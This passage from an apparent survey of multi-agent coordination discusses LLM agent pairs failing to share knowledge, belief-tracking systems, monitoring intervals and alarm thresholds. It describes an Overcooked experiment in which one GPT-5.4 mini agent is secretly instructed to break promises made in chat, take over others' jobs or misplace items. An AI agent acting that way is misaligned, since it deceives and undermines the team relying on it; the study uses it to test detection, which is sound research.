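(The last column averages the relative losses, so it differs slightly from what the other columns imply.)

A single agent lost less than 0.05 when it had to merge the two views. At least 80% of the pair's loss arose only when two agents had to merge them together. The models could handle the reasoning, but they were bad at finding out what their partner knew and using it.

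The three kinds of task had the same order of difficulty for all 11 models. Spatial tasks may be hardest because agents can number rows and columns differently, and one wrong step ruins the rest of a route. GPT-5's average success fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8%. Weaker models lost more, and the weakest lost about half of their solo success. On the constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. If the trend continues, models released since then probably lose less on these puzzles.

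Pairs of one strong and one weak model scored closer to two copies of the strong model than to two copies of the weak one. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.352, while GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5 scored 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which spoke first. Both mixed scores are above the midpoint between the two models' same-model scores (0.642) but well below the score for two copies of GPT-5. Sun and colleagues tried only three such pairings.

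### Where the conversations went wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failed conversations, grouped the descriptions into 16 themes, and sorted these into four stages at which a conversation can break down:

1. Grounding: each claim should come from something that one of the agents has seen. In a street-map task, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls with their rows and columns swapped. Its partner could not see any walls. It corrected some other coordinates but accepted the list, and the two planned their route around walls that weren't there.
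2. Querying: at least one agent should ask the other for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents with six clues each took turns announcing one clue per message and never asked a question. They got one of the puzzle's 12 cells right.
3. Integration: before deciding, an agent should write down what the two views show together. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze task after four messages, having agreed on a single move and never merged their maps.
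4. Re-derivation: the other agent should rework the answer before accepting it. In another DeepSeek pair, one agent drew a merged map with a wall in a certain cell, planned a route through that cell, and declared the answer final in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

A language model judged whether each conversation had passed each stage. Its verdicts agreed well with the majority view of four human experts on the first three stages and moderately on the fourth. About 67% of the failed conversations broke down at two or more stages, but 13% passed all four.

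To ask a useful question, an agent needs some idea of what its partner can see, which is a form of tracking. The fourth stage resembles the pilots' failure, except that the pilots trusted silence and these agents trust a partner's confident answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the 3,211 failed runs it analyzes mainly to failures to repair errors, verify answers and reach agreement, and less to isolated mistakes at the first attempt. Contributions that added little were about three times as common in the failures of seven-agent teams.

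Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage: to cite the source of every claim, to ask a specific question in the second message, to write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and to finish only after the other agent has shown its own recalculation. This closed about 38% of the gap between pairs and single agents (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). A prompt change would be unlikely to close this much of the gap if the failures were limits of reasoning.

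The most important instruction varied by task. Leaving out the recalculation rule removed nearly all the gain on spatial tasks, and leaving out the rule about sources removed it on relational tasks. On constraint tasks, the instruction to ask a question mattered most.

The instructions also increased the text per run by 43%, from 7,854 to 11,246 characters, although the average number of turns fell from 18.2 to 15.9. In that comparison the average score rose by only 0.037, about half the gain of 0.079 in the main experiment.

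### Writing down what a teammate believes

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, a system that, unlike those four instructions, requires an agent to say what it thinks its partner believes or will do next. The researchers tested it on pairs of agents that fetch objects or do household tasks, such as setting a table, in simulated homes and offices. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and can send messages.

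Before the task, one agent proposes which types of belief to record, the other reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree. This list partly replaces the library that the pilots' designer wrote. During the task, each agent records zero-order beliefs, which are about the world (for example, that Bob is holding a banana), and first-order beliefs, which are about what the partner believes. If Bob reports finding an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom.

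Each agent then goes through these steps:

1. It updates both kinds of belief from what it sees and from the messages it receives.
2. It predicts how the surroundings may change, what its partner intends and what its partner will do next.
3. It looks for beliefs that only one of them holds and for plans that conflict, such as both being about to search the same room.
4. If it finds a problem, it sends a message with the missing facts and its own intentions. Otherwise it acts without sending one.

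The third step resembles Kaminka and Tambe's comparison of plans, including their rule for teammates that must avoid doing the same thing. The fourth resembles STEAM's rule for when to communicate, except that a language model judges whether a message is worthwhile without calculating costs.

Wang and colleagues compared CoBel-World with CoELA, an earlier system whose agents write messages at fixed points. Better performance means delivering more objects or, on the household tasks, taking fewer steps on average.

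| Test | Model | CoELA | CoBel-World | Message tokens, CoELA | Message tokens, CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects delivered | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 901 |
| Objects delivered | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% | 79.7% | 3,000 | 641 |
| Objects delivered | Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 84.6% | 3,735 | 1,475 |
| Steps for household tasks | GPT-4o | 60.5 | 52.3 | 993 | 314 |
| Steps for household tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 55.7 | 1,111 | 296 |
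| Steps for household tasks | Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 65.1 | 1,336 | 304 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. In these household tasks, agents got a full description of the room they were in.)

CoBel-World did better in every row and sent 60% to 79% fewer tokens. Some of the gains look smaller beside conventional planners that use no language model. A pair of these planners delivered 75.8% of the objects and needed 68.9 steps for the household tasks, about four steps more than CoBel-World with Qwen3-32B. When the agents worked from camera images, CoBel-World with Qwen3-32B needed 99.3 steps and the planners needed 101.6.

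An agent that tracks its partner can help a team even if the partner doesn't do the same. In the delivery test, two CoELA agents scored 63%, a mixed pair 73% and two CoBel-World agents 80%.

When Wang and colleagues removed the module that updates and predicts beliefs, the household tasks took 68 steps instead of 52. Without it, the system did worse than CoELA, which has no such module. The module also predicts the state of the surroundings and decides when to send messages, so the experiment can't show how much of the 16-step increase came from losing the ability to reason about the partner.

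### The cost that the token counts leave out

The saving in tokens covers only messages, because Wang and colleagues did not count the tokens that agents use to update and predict beliefs. They also measured steps instead of seconds, so an agent that thinks for a minute before each step would score the same as one that thinks for a second.

A rough calculation suggests that CoBel-World may well use more tokens in total than CoELA, even though its agents' messages are shorter. In the household tasks with GPT-4o, the messages of its two agents used 679 fewer tokens per episode. Each agent takes 52 steps, so the saving is about 6.5 tokens per agent per step. Even if the agents reasoned about beliefs on only one step in ten, 65 extra tokens each time would cancel the saving. CoBel-World has four separate prompts for updating and predicting beliefs, and the limit on the model's output was 512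 tokens. CoELA's agents also reason before they write and plan, so only a count of all tokens for both systems would show which uses more.

In the terms of Kaminka and Tambe's 1997 rule, CoBel-World does more tracking so that it can communicate less. The extra reasoning can be worthwhile in the household tasks, where each message uses up a step. It also makes sense when messages are slow or dangerous, as they were for the pilots, but it is a poor choice for a team of coding agents whose main expense is the tokens they generate.

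Reasoning more about a partner can also do harm. If two people meet in a corridor and each steps to where they expect the other not to be, they may still collide. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) argues that it matters whether partners reason about each other to the same depth, and that going a level deeper doesn't always help. The two pilots who swapped plans because each adopted the other's had a similar problem.

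### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Many benchmarks test it in language models with questions about a story or a game. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that such benchmarks are "broken" for language models. As Ishfaq and Melo summarise the problem, a model that correctly predicts a partner's belief may not use that prediction when choosing an action.

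In one of CoBel-World's failures, Alice correctly recorded that Bob was last seen in an office, then chose to search the same office. A test of her beliefs would have scored this one as correct, but the belief didn't change what she did. In other failures, the beliefs were wrong. For example, Alice wrote that she would keep exploring the office and take objects to the bed, and the system recorded that she believed the bed was in the office.

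The gap also appears in benchmarks that Ishfaq and Melo cite. On questions about a cooperative game, models scored above 80% when asked about the rules and surroundings but below 40% when they had to infer what a partner knew. In *EnactToM* (2026), which places agents in a simulated household, frontier models could report their partners' beliefs but completed none of the hardest tasks.

This shows that good answers are not enough, but agents that scored 0% may still have known what their partners believed and failed to plan around it. The hard tasks also require answers in a formal planning notation, which could itself cause errors. Sun and colleagues' version with both views in one agent is useful because it measures how well a model does when it no longer has to find out what a partner knows. A similar control that told the agent its partner's true beliefs would help show whether it then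 acts correctly.

A team may coordinate well without its agents predicting what their teammates will do, so good coordination is not proof of prediction. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* tested this by varying what agents could learn about each other. The improvements came from agents reacting to shared information, chiefly a structured description of their partner's current state. Asking them to anticipate the partner as well did not reliably improve results further. This doesn't contradict the results for CoBel-World, since its agents also shared information and Wang and colleagues did not test the effects of sharing and prediction separately. Designers should probably give agents a clear view of what their teammates are doing before spending compute on reasoning about what their teammates think.

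Kaminka and Tambe measured how many actual disagreements a monitor detected with the pilots, but neither kind of test measures this for language-model agents. A comparable experiment would give one agent an outdated plan without telling the others, then count how often they noticed and how often they raised an alarm when the team was working normally.

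## How much attention monitoring deserves when time is short

A pilot that tracks its teammates has less time for flying. Looking takes time and energy, and a soccer player who turns to check on a defender loses sight of the ball. Working out what a teammate is doing takes computation. *On Integrated Multi-Agent Intention Recognition Systems* (Cohen-Nov Slapak, 2008) divides an agent's computational load into carrying out its own plans and recognising other agents' intentions. The recognition load grows with the number of teammates the agent watches and the number of explanations that fit each one's behaviour.

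An agent may have little processing power to spare for monitoring. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, describe robots that pursue intruders as a team and have only 20% of their processors for control and monitoring together. On some tasks, a robot had to recalculate its route at least once a second, so the designers simplified both the route calculation and the monitoring.

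Speaking up takes more of the watcher's time and interrupts the teammate, who has to deal with the message even if nothing was wrong. A watcher that counts only its own time will therefore speak too often. The amount of watching and the amount of messaging can vary separately, since an agent can watch constantly without sending a message, and a team can talk all the time while hardly looking at what anyone does.

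### How often to check

A simple model shows how these costs determine the best interval between checks. Suppose that a check costs the team *c* seconds of work, that failures arrive at an average rate of *λ* per second, and that a failure wastes a fraction *d* of the team's work until someone finds it. If the watcher checks every *T* seconds, a failure will have lasted *T*/2 seconds on average when a check finds it. The share of its working time that the team loses is then

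$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda d T}{2}$$

Frequent checks make the first term large, and rare checks make the second term large. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a check takes 1 second, a failure occurs every 200 seconds on average (*λ* = 0.005), and each failure wastes a quarter of the team's work until it is detected (*d* = 0.25). The best interval between checks is then √1600, or 40 seconds. Checks and undetected failures each take 2.5% of the team's time, so the team loses 5% in total.

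An approximately right interval is good enough. Checking every 20 or 80 seconds would raise the loss only from 5% to 6.25%. But checking every 4 seconds would take 25% of the team's time, as much as leaving a failure unrepaired.

Checking may not be worthwhile on a short mission. With the same numbers, a team that never checked would lose about 200 seconds to failures over a 1,000-second mission. Over a 40-second mission, it would lose slightly less than 1 second, which is less time than a single check would take.

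False alarms lengthen the best interval between checks and increase the loss. Suppose that one check in ten raises a false alarm, which takes up 30 seconds of the team's time. This adds an average of 3 seconds to each check, so *c* rises from 1 to 4. The best interval doubles to 80 seconds and the loss doubles to 10%. Of that 10%, looking accounts for 1.25 points, false alarms for 3.75 and undetected failures for 5. Checks that miss more failures shorten the best interval. If each check had a 50% chance of detecting an existing failure, and there were no false alarms, the best interval would be 23 seconds and the loss would be about 8.7%.

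That last calculation assumes that a second look has an independent chance of success. This is untrue when the teammate's behavior is ambiguous, as with a scout that may be on F or W. The watcher should then look at someone else or ask.

The model also assumes that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, with rarely more than one between checks. It ignores the effort of repairs, although a fixed amount per repair would leave the best interval unchanged, because the team would spend it however often it checked. Finally, it assumes that the loss from a failure builds up steadily. This is unrealistic for the attacker that flew on towards the enemy, since it might lose little for several minutes and then be shot down, so the watcher must check often enough to find the failure before the helicopter comes within range.

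### Checking more often when trouble is likely

Regular checks are the best policy only when the watcher has no idea when something will happen. In *Genetic Programming to Learn an Agent's Monitoring Strategy*, Atkin and Cohen (1993) studied a watcher that did have some idea, a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. The robot could measure the distance with sonar, but each measurement used energy, and measurements were less accurate at longer range.

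A robot approaching an obstacle can measure its distance at regular intervals, or it can move a fixed fraction of the estimated distance, measure again, and repeat. Atkin and Cohen call the second strategy proportional reduction. If the obstacle is 32 units away and the robot moves half the remaining distance each time, it measures at the start, after moving 16 units, and then after moving another 8, 4, 2 and 1. Measuring every 5 units takes about the same number of checks. If the distance doubles, the halving strategy needs only one extra check, whereas measuring at regular intervals needs twice as many as before.

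Atkin and Cohen used a genetic algorithm instead of programming either strategy themselves. It started with 800 random programs of 30 commands each, then selected, combined and altered the best ones over hundreds of generations. They ran it for every combination of five levels of sonar error and three ranges of distance. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the best program used some version of proportional reduction, though several of these programs measured only once. Regular checking never won, although Atkin and Cohen had expected it to when the sonar was very inaccurate. In two combinations with large errors, the best program steered past the obstacle without measuring at all.

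People use similar strategies. Atkin and Cohen cite an experiment in which children had to take cupcakes out of an oven on time. Fourteen-year-olds used a form of proportional reduction, while ten-year-olds checked at regular intervals. In their later paper *Monitoring strategies for embedded agents* (1996), Atkin and Cohen found only a few general strategies, in particular regular checking and shrinking intervals, and speculated that there are no others.

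On a flight to the way-point that is expected to take 32 minutes, a helicopter pilot could check its teammates at shrinking intervals, for example after 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 minutes. Both of the failures described at the start happened when the team should have changed plans, so checks made halfway through a long flight would usually find nothing. In the model above, the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so if failures are nine times as likely around a change of plan, the pilot should check three times as often then.

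Cohen-Nov Slapak treats plan recognition as sampling, with the watcher checking at intervals instead of continuously, as one might measure a temperature. Longer fixed intervals reduce computation but make the watcher's picture less accurate. Cohen-Nov Slapak also tried varying the intervals with the watcher's uncertainty, the load from recognition, or both. In tests on two simulators, varying intervals did significantly better than fixed ones.

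Uncertainty about a teammate is a useful guide to where to look only if another look can reduce it. An attacker that looked most often at the teammate it was least sure about would keep watching the scout. Choosing when to look is also harder in a team than for a single robot. Carlin and Zilberstein (2010) point out in *Decentralized Decision Making with Anytime Algorithms* that agents solving different parts of a problem are each unsure how much progress the others have made.

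### Four cooks, one of them unreliable

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tests whether language-model agents use their checks well, a question the models above leave open. The experiment puts an unreliable member in a team of four, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. The agents play a version of Overcooked, with 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many onion-and-tomato soups as they can. Player 1 fetches onions, Player 2 fetches tomatoes, Player 3 slices both and carries the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves.

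Each agent uses the model to choose its next target and write chat messages, while an ordinary program moves it around the kitchen. The agent can reply when a teammate addresses it, and a simple detector prompts it to speak when there may be a problem, such as a stalled pot or a stuck player. The detector does not identify the problem, so the agent must infer it from the map, the players' recent actions and the chat.

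In three quarters of the rounds, Player 2 has hidden instructions to misbehave in one of these ways:

- **Breaking promises:** it agrees to a task in chat and then does something else.
- **Taking over:** it does its own job but also keeps doing parts of its teammates' jobs.
- **Misplacing:** it keeps to its role and talks cooperatively, but leaves items on random tables instead of where the next player needs them.

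Heo and colleagues tuned Player 2's instructions so that it misbehaved on about 30% of the relevant steps. Nothing its teammates said could change those instructions, so the team could recover only by reorganising around it. The researchers ran 30 rounds of each combination of three kitchens, four versions of Player 2 (one of them reliable) and two sets of monitoring instructions, for a total of 720 rounds.

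The table shows the results under the weaker monitoring instructions. "Named" means that at least one message directed a correction at Player 2, and "named with a diagnosis" means that the same message also described what had gone wrong.

| Player 2's behaviour | Named | Named with a diagnosis | First sign that someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking promises | 90% of rounds | 61% | action 47 |
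| Taking over | 88% | 54% | action 42 |
| Misplacing | 97% | 31% | action 77 |

Misplacing took longest to notice because a single tomato on the wrong table looks harmless until several steps later, when another player has nothing to slice. To catch a broken promise, an agent only has to compare what Player 2 said with what it did next. To catch a takeover, it has to compare Player 2's actions with everyone's roles.

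The high rates of naming are weaker evidence of detection than they look, because the standard prompt told an agent to address a specific player by name whenever the detector triggered it. If tomatoes were missing, an agent would naturally address Player 2, whose job was to fetch them, whether or not it suspected anything. Heo and colleagues don't report how often agents corrected Player 2 when it was reliable, so the naming rates can't be compared with a false alarm rate.

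Recovery varied much more between problems than naming did. Once someone had noticed a problem, the team's rate of serving soups rose clearly when Player 2 was breaking promises, rose less when it was taking over, and hardly changed when it was misplacing items. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the diagnosis. A message saying that the tomatoes were already in the pot, and that the speaker would serve, told the team how things stood and who would do what. In nearly half of the corrections in the promise-breaking rounds, the speaker likewise changed its own plan instead of giving Player 2 an order.

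When Player 2 was misplacing items, agents made the same request at least twice without adding any information in 64 of 90 rounds. Some messages described the missing ingredient, but that was only the symptom. It would have been more useful to say that Player 2 had left the ingredient on a table across the room.

The experiment did not assign diagnoses to rounds at random, so they may not have caused the recovery. It may be easier to see and describe what is wrong when a round is going well. Within each kind of misbehaviour, rounds with a diagnosis ended with only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups on average than all the rounds in which someone identified Player 2. Diagnosis is a plausible explanation for the difference between the three kinds, but some kinds are also easier to work around, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

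### What stronger instructions cost

Heo and colleagues compared the soups served under weaker and stronger instructions. The weaker ones told agents to find the bottleneck and ask the player responsible for that job to deal with it. The stronger ones required a message that named the responsible player, stated the observed problem and gave one order to correct it.

| Player 2's behaviour | Weaker instructions | Stronger instructions |
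|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaking promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplacing | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger instructions helped most in the hardest case, but a healthy team made 37.5% fewer soups with them, equivalent to losing about 68 seconds of a 180-second round. According to Heo and colleagues, agents mistook ordinary variation for failure and sent unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the agent that wrote it and the one that had to respond.

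Whether the stronger instructions help overall depends on how often teammates are unreliable. Suppose Player 2 is either reliable or misplacing items. The stronger instructions gain 2.1 soups when Player 2 is misplacing items and lose 3.0 when Player 2 is reliable, so they increase the average number of soups only if Player 2 is misplacing items in more than about 59% of rounds. If all three kinds of misbehaviour are equally common, the figure rises to about 73%. Few designers would keep using a team in which one member misbehaved that often.

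Even these gains are uncertain, because Heo and colleagues elsewhere give different averages for the weaker instructions across the three kitchens: 7.4 soups with a reliable Player 2, 6.0 with broken promises, 6.3 with takeovers and 4.7 with misplaced items. Compared with these averages, the stronger instructions would have brought almost no gain with misplaced items (4.7 to 4.8) or takeovers (6.3 to 6.5). The two sets of averages may differ because the comparison of instructions used 30 pairs of rounds for each kind of Player 2. The loss in healthy teams remains large with either set.

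That loss includes the effects of writing messages, interrupting teammates and sending them off to fix things that were not broken, as well as the effect of watching them. The stronger instructions changed what agents had to say, and the standard prompt already told a triggered agent that it "must say something". To measure the effect of watching alone, researchers could have agents assess their teammates as carefully as before but keep the assessment private. In this kitchen that effect might be small, because a separate call to the model handles the chat while the player keeps moving.

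The results also do not fit the idea that talking reduces output by a fixed amount. Under the stronger instructions, teams with a promise-breaking member served 6.5 soups, 1.5 more than fully reliable teams. If talking always reduced output by three soups, the teams with a promise-breaking member should have lost soups too, unless better corrections happened to make up nearly all of the loss. Unnecessary corrections may do more damage than necessary ones because they disrupt a division of work that was going well.

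Thinking longer can also hurt performance when time is short. GPT-5.4 served fewer soups than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, 6.9 versus 7.4 with a reliable team and 4.3 versus 4.7 with misplaced items. Based on early trial runs, Heo and colleagues suggest that the larger model spent more of its turns deliberating in chat.

### Watching and helping in human teams

A group can achieve less than its members' abilities would allow. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called this shortfall process loss, meaning the effort that goes into working together instead of into the work itself. Heo and colleagues see the healthy team's lost soups as a version of it.

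The benefits of monitoring can also outweigh the time and attention it takes. In *The Influence of Team Monitoring on Team Processes and Performance* (Marks and Panzer, 2004), 32 teams of three people carried out a simulated air-combat exercise. The more team members monitored each other, the better they coordinated and the more feedback they gave, and both were associated with better performance. The benefit came from what members did with the information, which is consistent with the kitchen results, where naming a teammate was useful mainly when the message helped others adjust.

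A 2014 study of health-care teams, summarised in a UC San Diego reading list, found that higher- and lower-performing teams monitored their members about equally often. Frequency is therefore a poor measure of how well a team monitors. Two nurses may glance at a colleague equally often, but only one may notice that the colleague needs help.

In *Harmful Help*, Barnes and colleagues (2008) found that people who gave teammates a lot of help neglected their own tasks, and that people who received a lot of help did less of their own work afterwards. An agent deciding whether to help a struggling teammate should therefore count the work it will leave undone, as well as the time it takes to notice the problem. In the kitchen, an agent that covers for Player 2 leaves its own station.

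Expected help can also hide a failure. Heo and colleagues made Player 2 the unreliable one in most rounds, but tried every position in a small trial. Players 3 and 4 were allowed to help fetch ingredients early in the round, before they had any slicing or cooking to do. When one of them misplaced items, the others took until action 138 or 118 to notice, compared with 72 to 77 for Players 1 and 2. They were also slower to notice when Player 3 or 4 took over other jobs. These figures are rough, with only five rounds per kitchen for each position, but a reasonable explanation is that doing someone else's job is no longer a sign of trouble when everyone may do everyone's job.

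### When a suspicion is worth a message

A watcher that suspects a failure has to weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of saying nothing. If *p* is the probability that the failure is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss if the failure goes unreported, speaking is better than silence when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + L}$$

With the invented numbers from the checking model, a false alarm wastes 30 seconds and a failure wastes a quarter of the team's work. If ten minutes of the mission remain, an unreported failure would waste 150 seconds, so the watcher should speak when the probability of a failure is above 17%. With one minute left, the failure would waste only 15 seconds, and the threshold rises to 67%. The optimistic and pessimistic rules are the extremes, since the watcher reports a failure only when it is certain under the optimistic rule and whenever it is possible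 under the pessimistic rule.

Kaminka and Tambe used a broadly similar threshold for their alarm level, a weighted sum of a pilot's warnings. Their program kept a separate total for each kind of problem, such as a fault in the aircraft's speed, and lowered that total after a repair. A warning that repeated too often triggered a further warning.

The sum counts every warning as new evidence, which can mislead the pilot. A sensor that repeats the same faulty reading ten times has provided one piece of evidence. A designer could add up warnings only when they come from different sources, or give each repetition less weight than the one before.

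Repetition can still be informative if the innocent explanation would have ended by now. Teammates often disagree briefly while they change plans, as the soccer players did. Suppose these disagreements last six steps on average and are equally likely to end at any step. A watcher that waits 18 steps will then see about 95% of them end on their own, but it will report each lasting failure 18 steps late. That delay matters little in a game of 6,000 steps but might matter a lot to a pilot approaching the enemy.

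Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992), in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*, measured this trade-off for vehicles trying to reach a destination on time. Their program allowed each vehicle a little slack at the start, then predicted failure as soon as the vehicle fell behind a line of steady progress towards the deadline. Less slack gave earlier warnings, but also more false alarms about vehicles that would have caught up.

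In a simulation of 1,139 journeys between points 70 km apart in Yellowstone National Park, 654 arrived within the 15,000-second deadline and 485 did not. One possible rule, predicting failure if at least 60 km remained after 5,000 seconds, caught 54% of the late journeys and gave a false alarm on about 6% of the others. 88% of its alarms were correct.

That last figure depends on how common failures are, and here almost half the journeys failed. If only 5% had failed, the same rule would have been right about one alarm in three. A team that rarely fails therefore needs either stronger evidence before raising an alarm or alarms that take less effort to handle. Cohen and colleagues add that a correct warning is worth less later in a plan, and a false one does more harm because the team would abandon more completed work.

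Even important information is not always worth an alert. Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information, which is how much it would help someone decide, from the value of an alert, which also accounts for the effects of interrupting them. Alerting a commander that a unit is late has little value if the commander already knows or is dealing with an attack. But reminding a commander of something old can be worthwhile if a decision depends on it and the commander seems to have forgotten.

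They built an assistant on these principles for army units of up to about 600 people and vehicles. It compares the plan with reports of where everyone is, and estimates the value of each possible alert with rules that military experts helped write. By default, it treats a unit as late once it is 30 seconds behind schedule, and as out of position once it is 150 metres from where the plan puts it. It waits 120 seconds before repeating the same kind of alert about the same friendly unit, and 90 seconds for the same enemy. After 12 minutes, it stops counting an alert as a reason to stay silent, because the user may have forgotten it.

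In a 90-minute simulated battle, the assistant sent the commander of the largest unit 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds. The experts and developers judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts in this scenario were not worth sending and that the assistant had missed nothing important. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this with a children's intensive-care unit in which 86% of alarms were false, but the two figures measure different things, since an alert can be true and still not be worth sending. Wilkins and colleagues did not test whether commanders made better decisions with the assistant, and they deliberately set it to send too many alerts rather than too few.

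Language models can now make some of these judgments without hand-written rules for each mission. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a discussion among several people and decides after each message whether to speak. It looks for problems such as a forgotten constraint, an argument going in circles or a plan with no one responsible for it. It writes a short message to address a problem only if the group does not seem to be solving it.

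The test covered 3,244 points in discussions, and silence was the right choice at half of them. With each of five language models, the agent intervened more appropriately and interrupted less than the same model did when it just wrote the next message. That comparison favours the agent, because a model asked for the next message will normally write one. A talkative agent would also do worse in a healthy team than in this test, because nearly every message it sent about a suspected failure would be a false alarm.
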